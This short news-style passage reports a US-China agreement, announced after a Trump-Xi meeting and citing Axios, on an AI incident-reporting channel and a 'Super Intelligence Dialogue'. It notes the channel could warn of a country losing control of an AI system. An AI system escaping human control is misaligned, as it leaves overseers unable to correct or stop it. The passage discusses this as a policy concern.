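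On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either country could use the channel to warn the other that it had lost control of a system, but neither could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.
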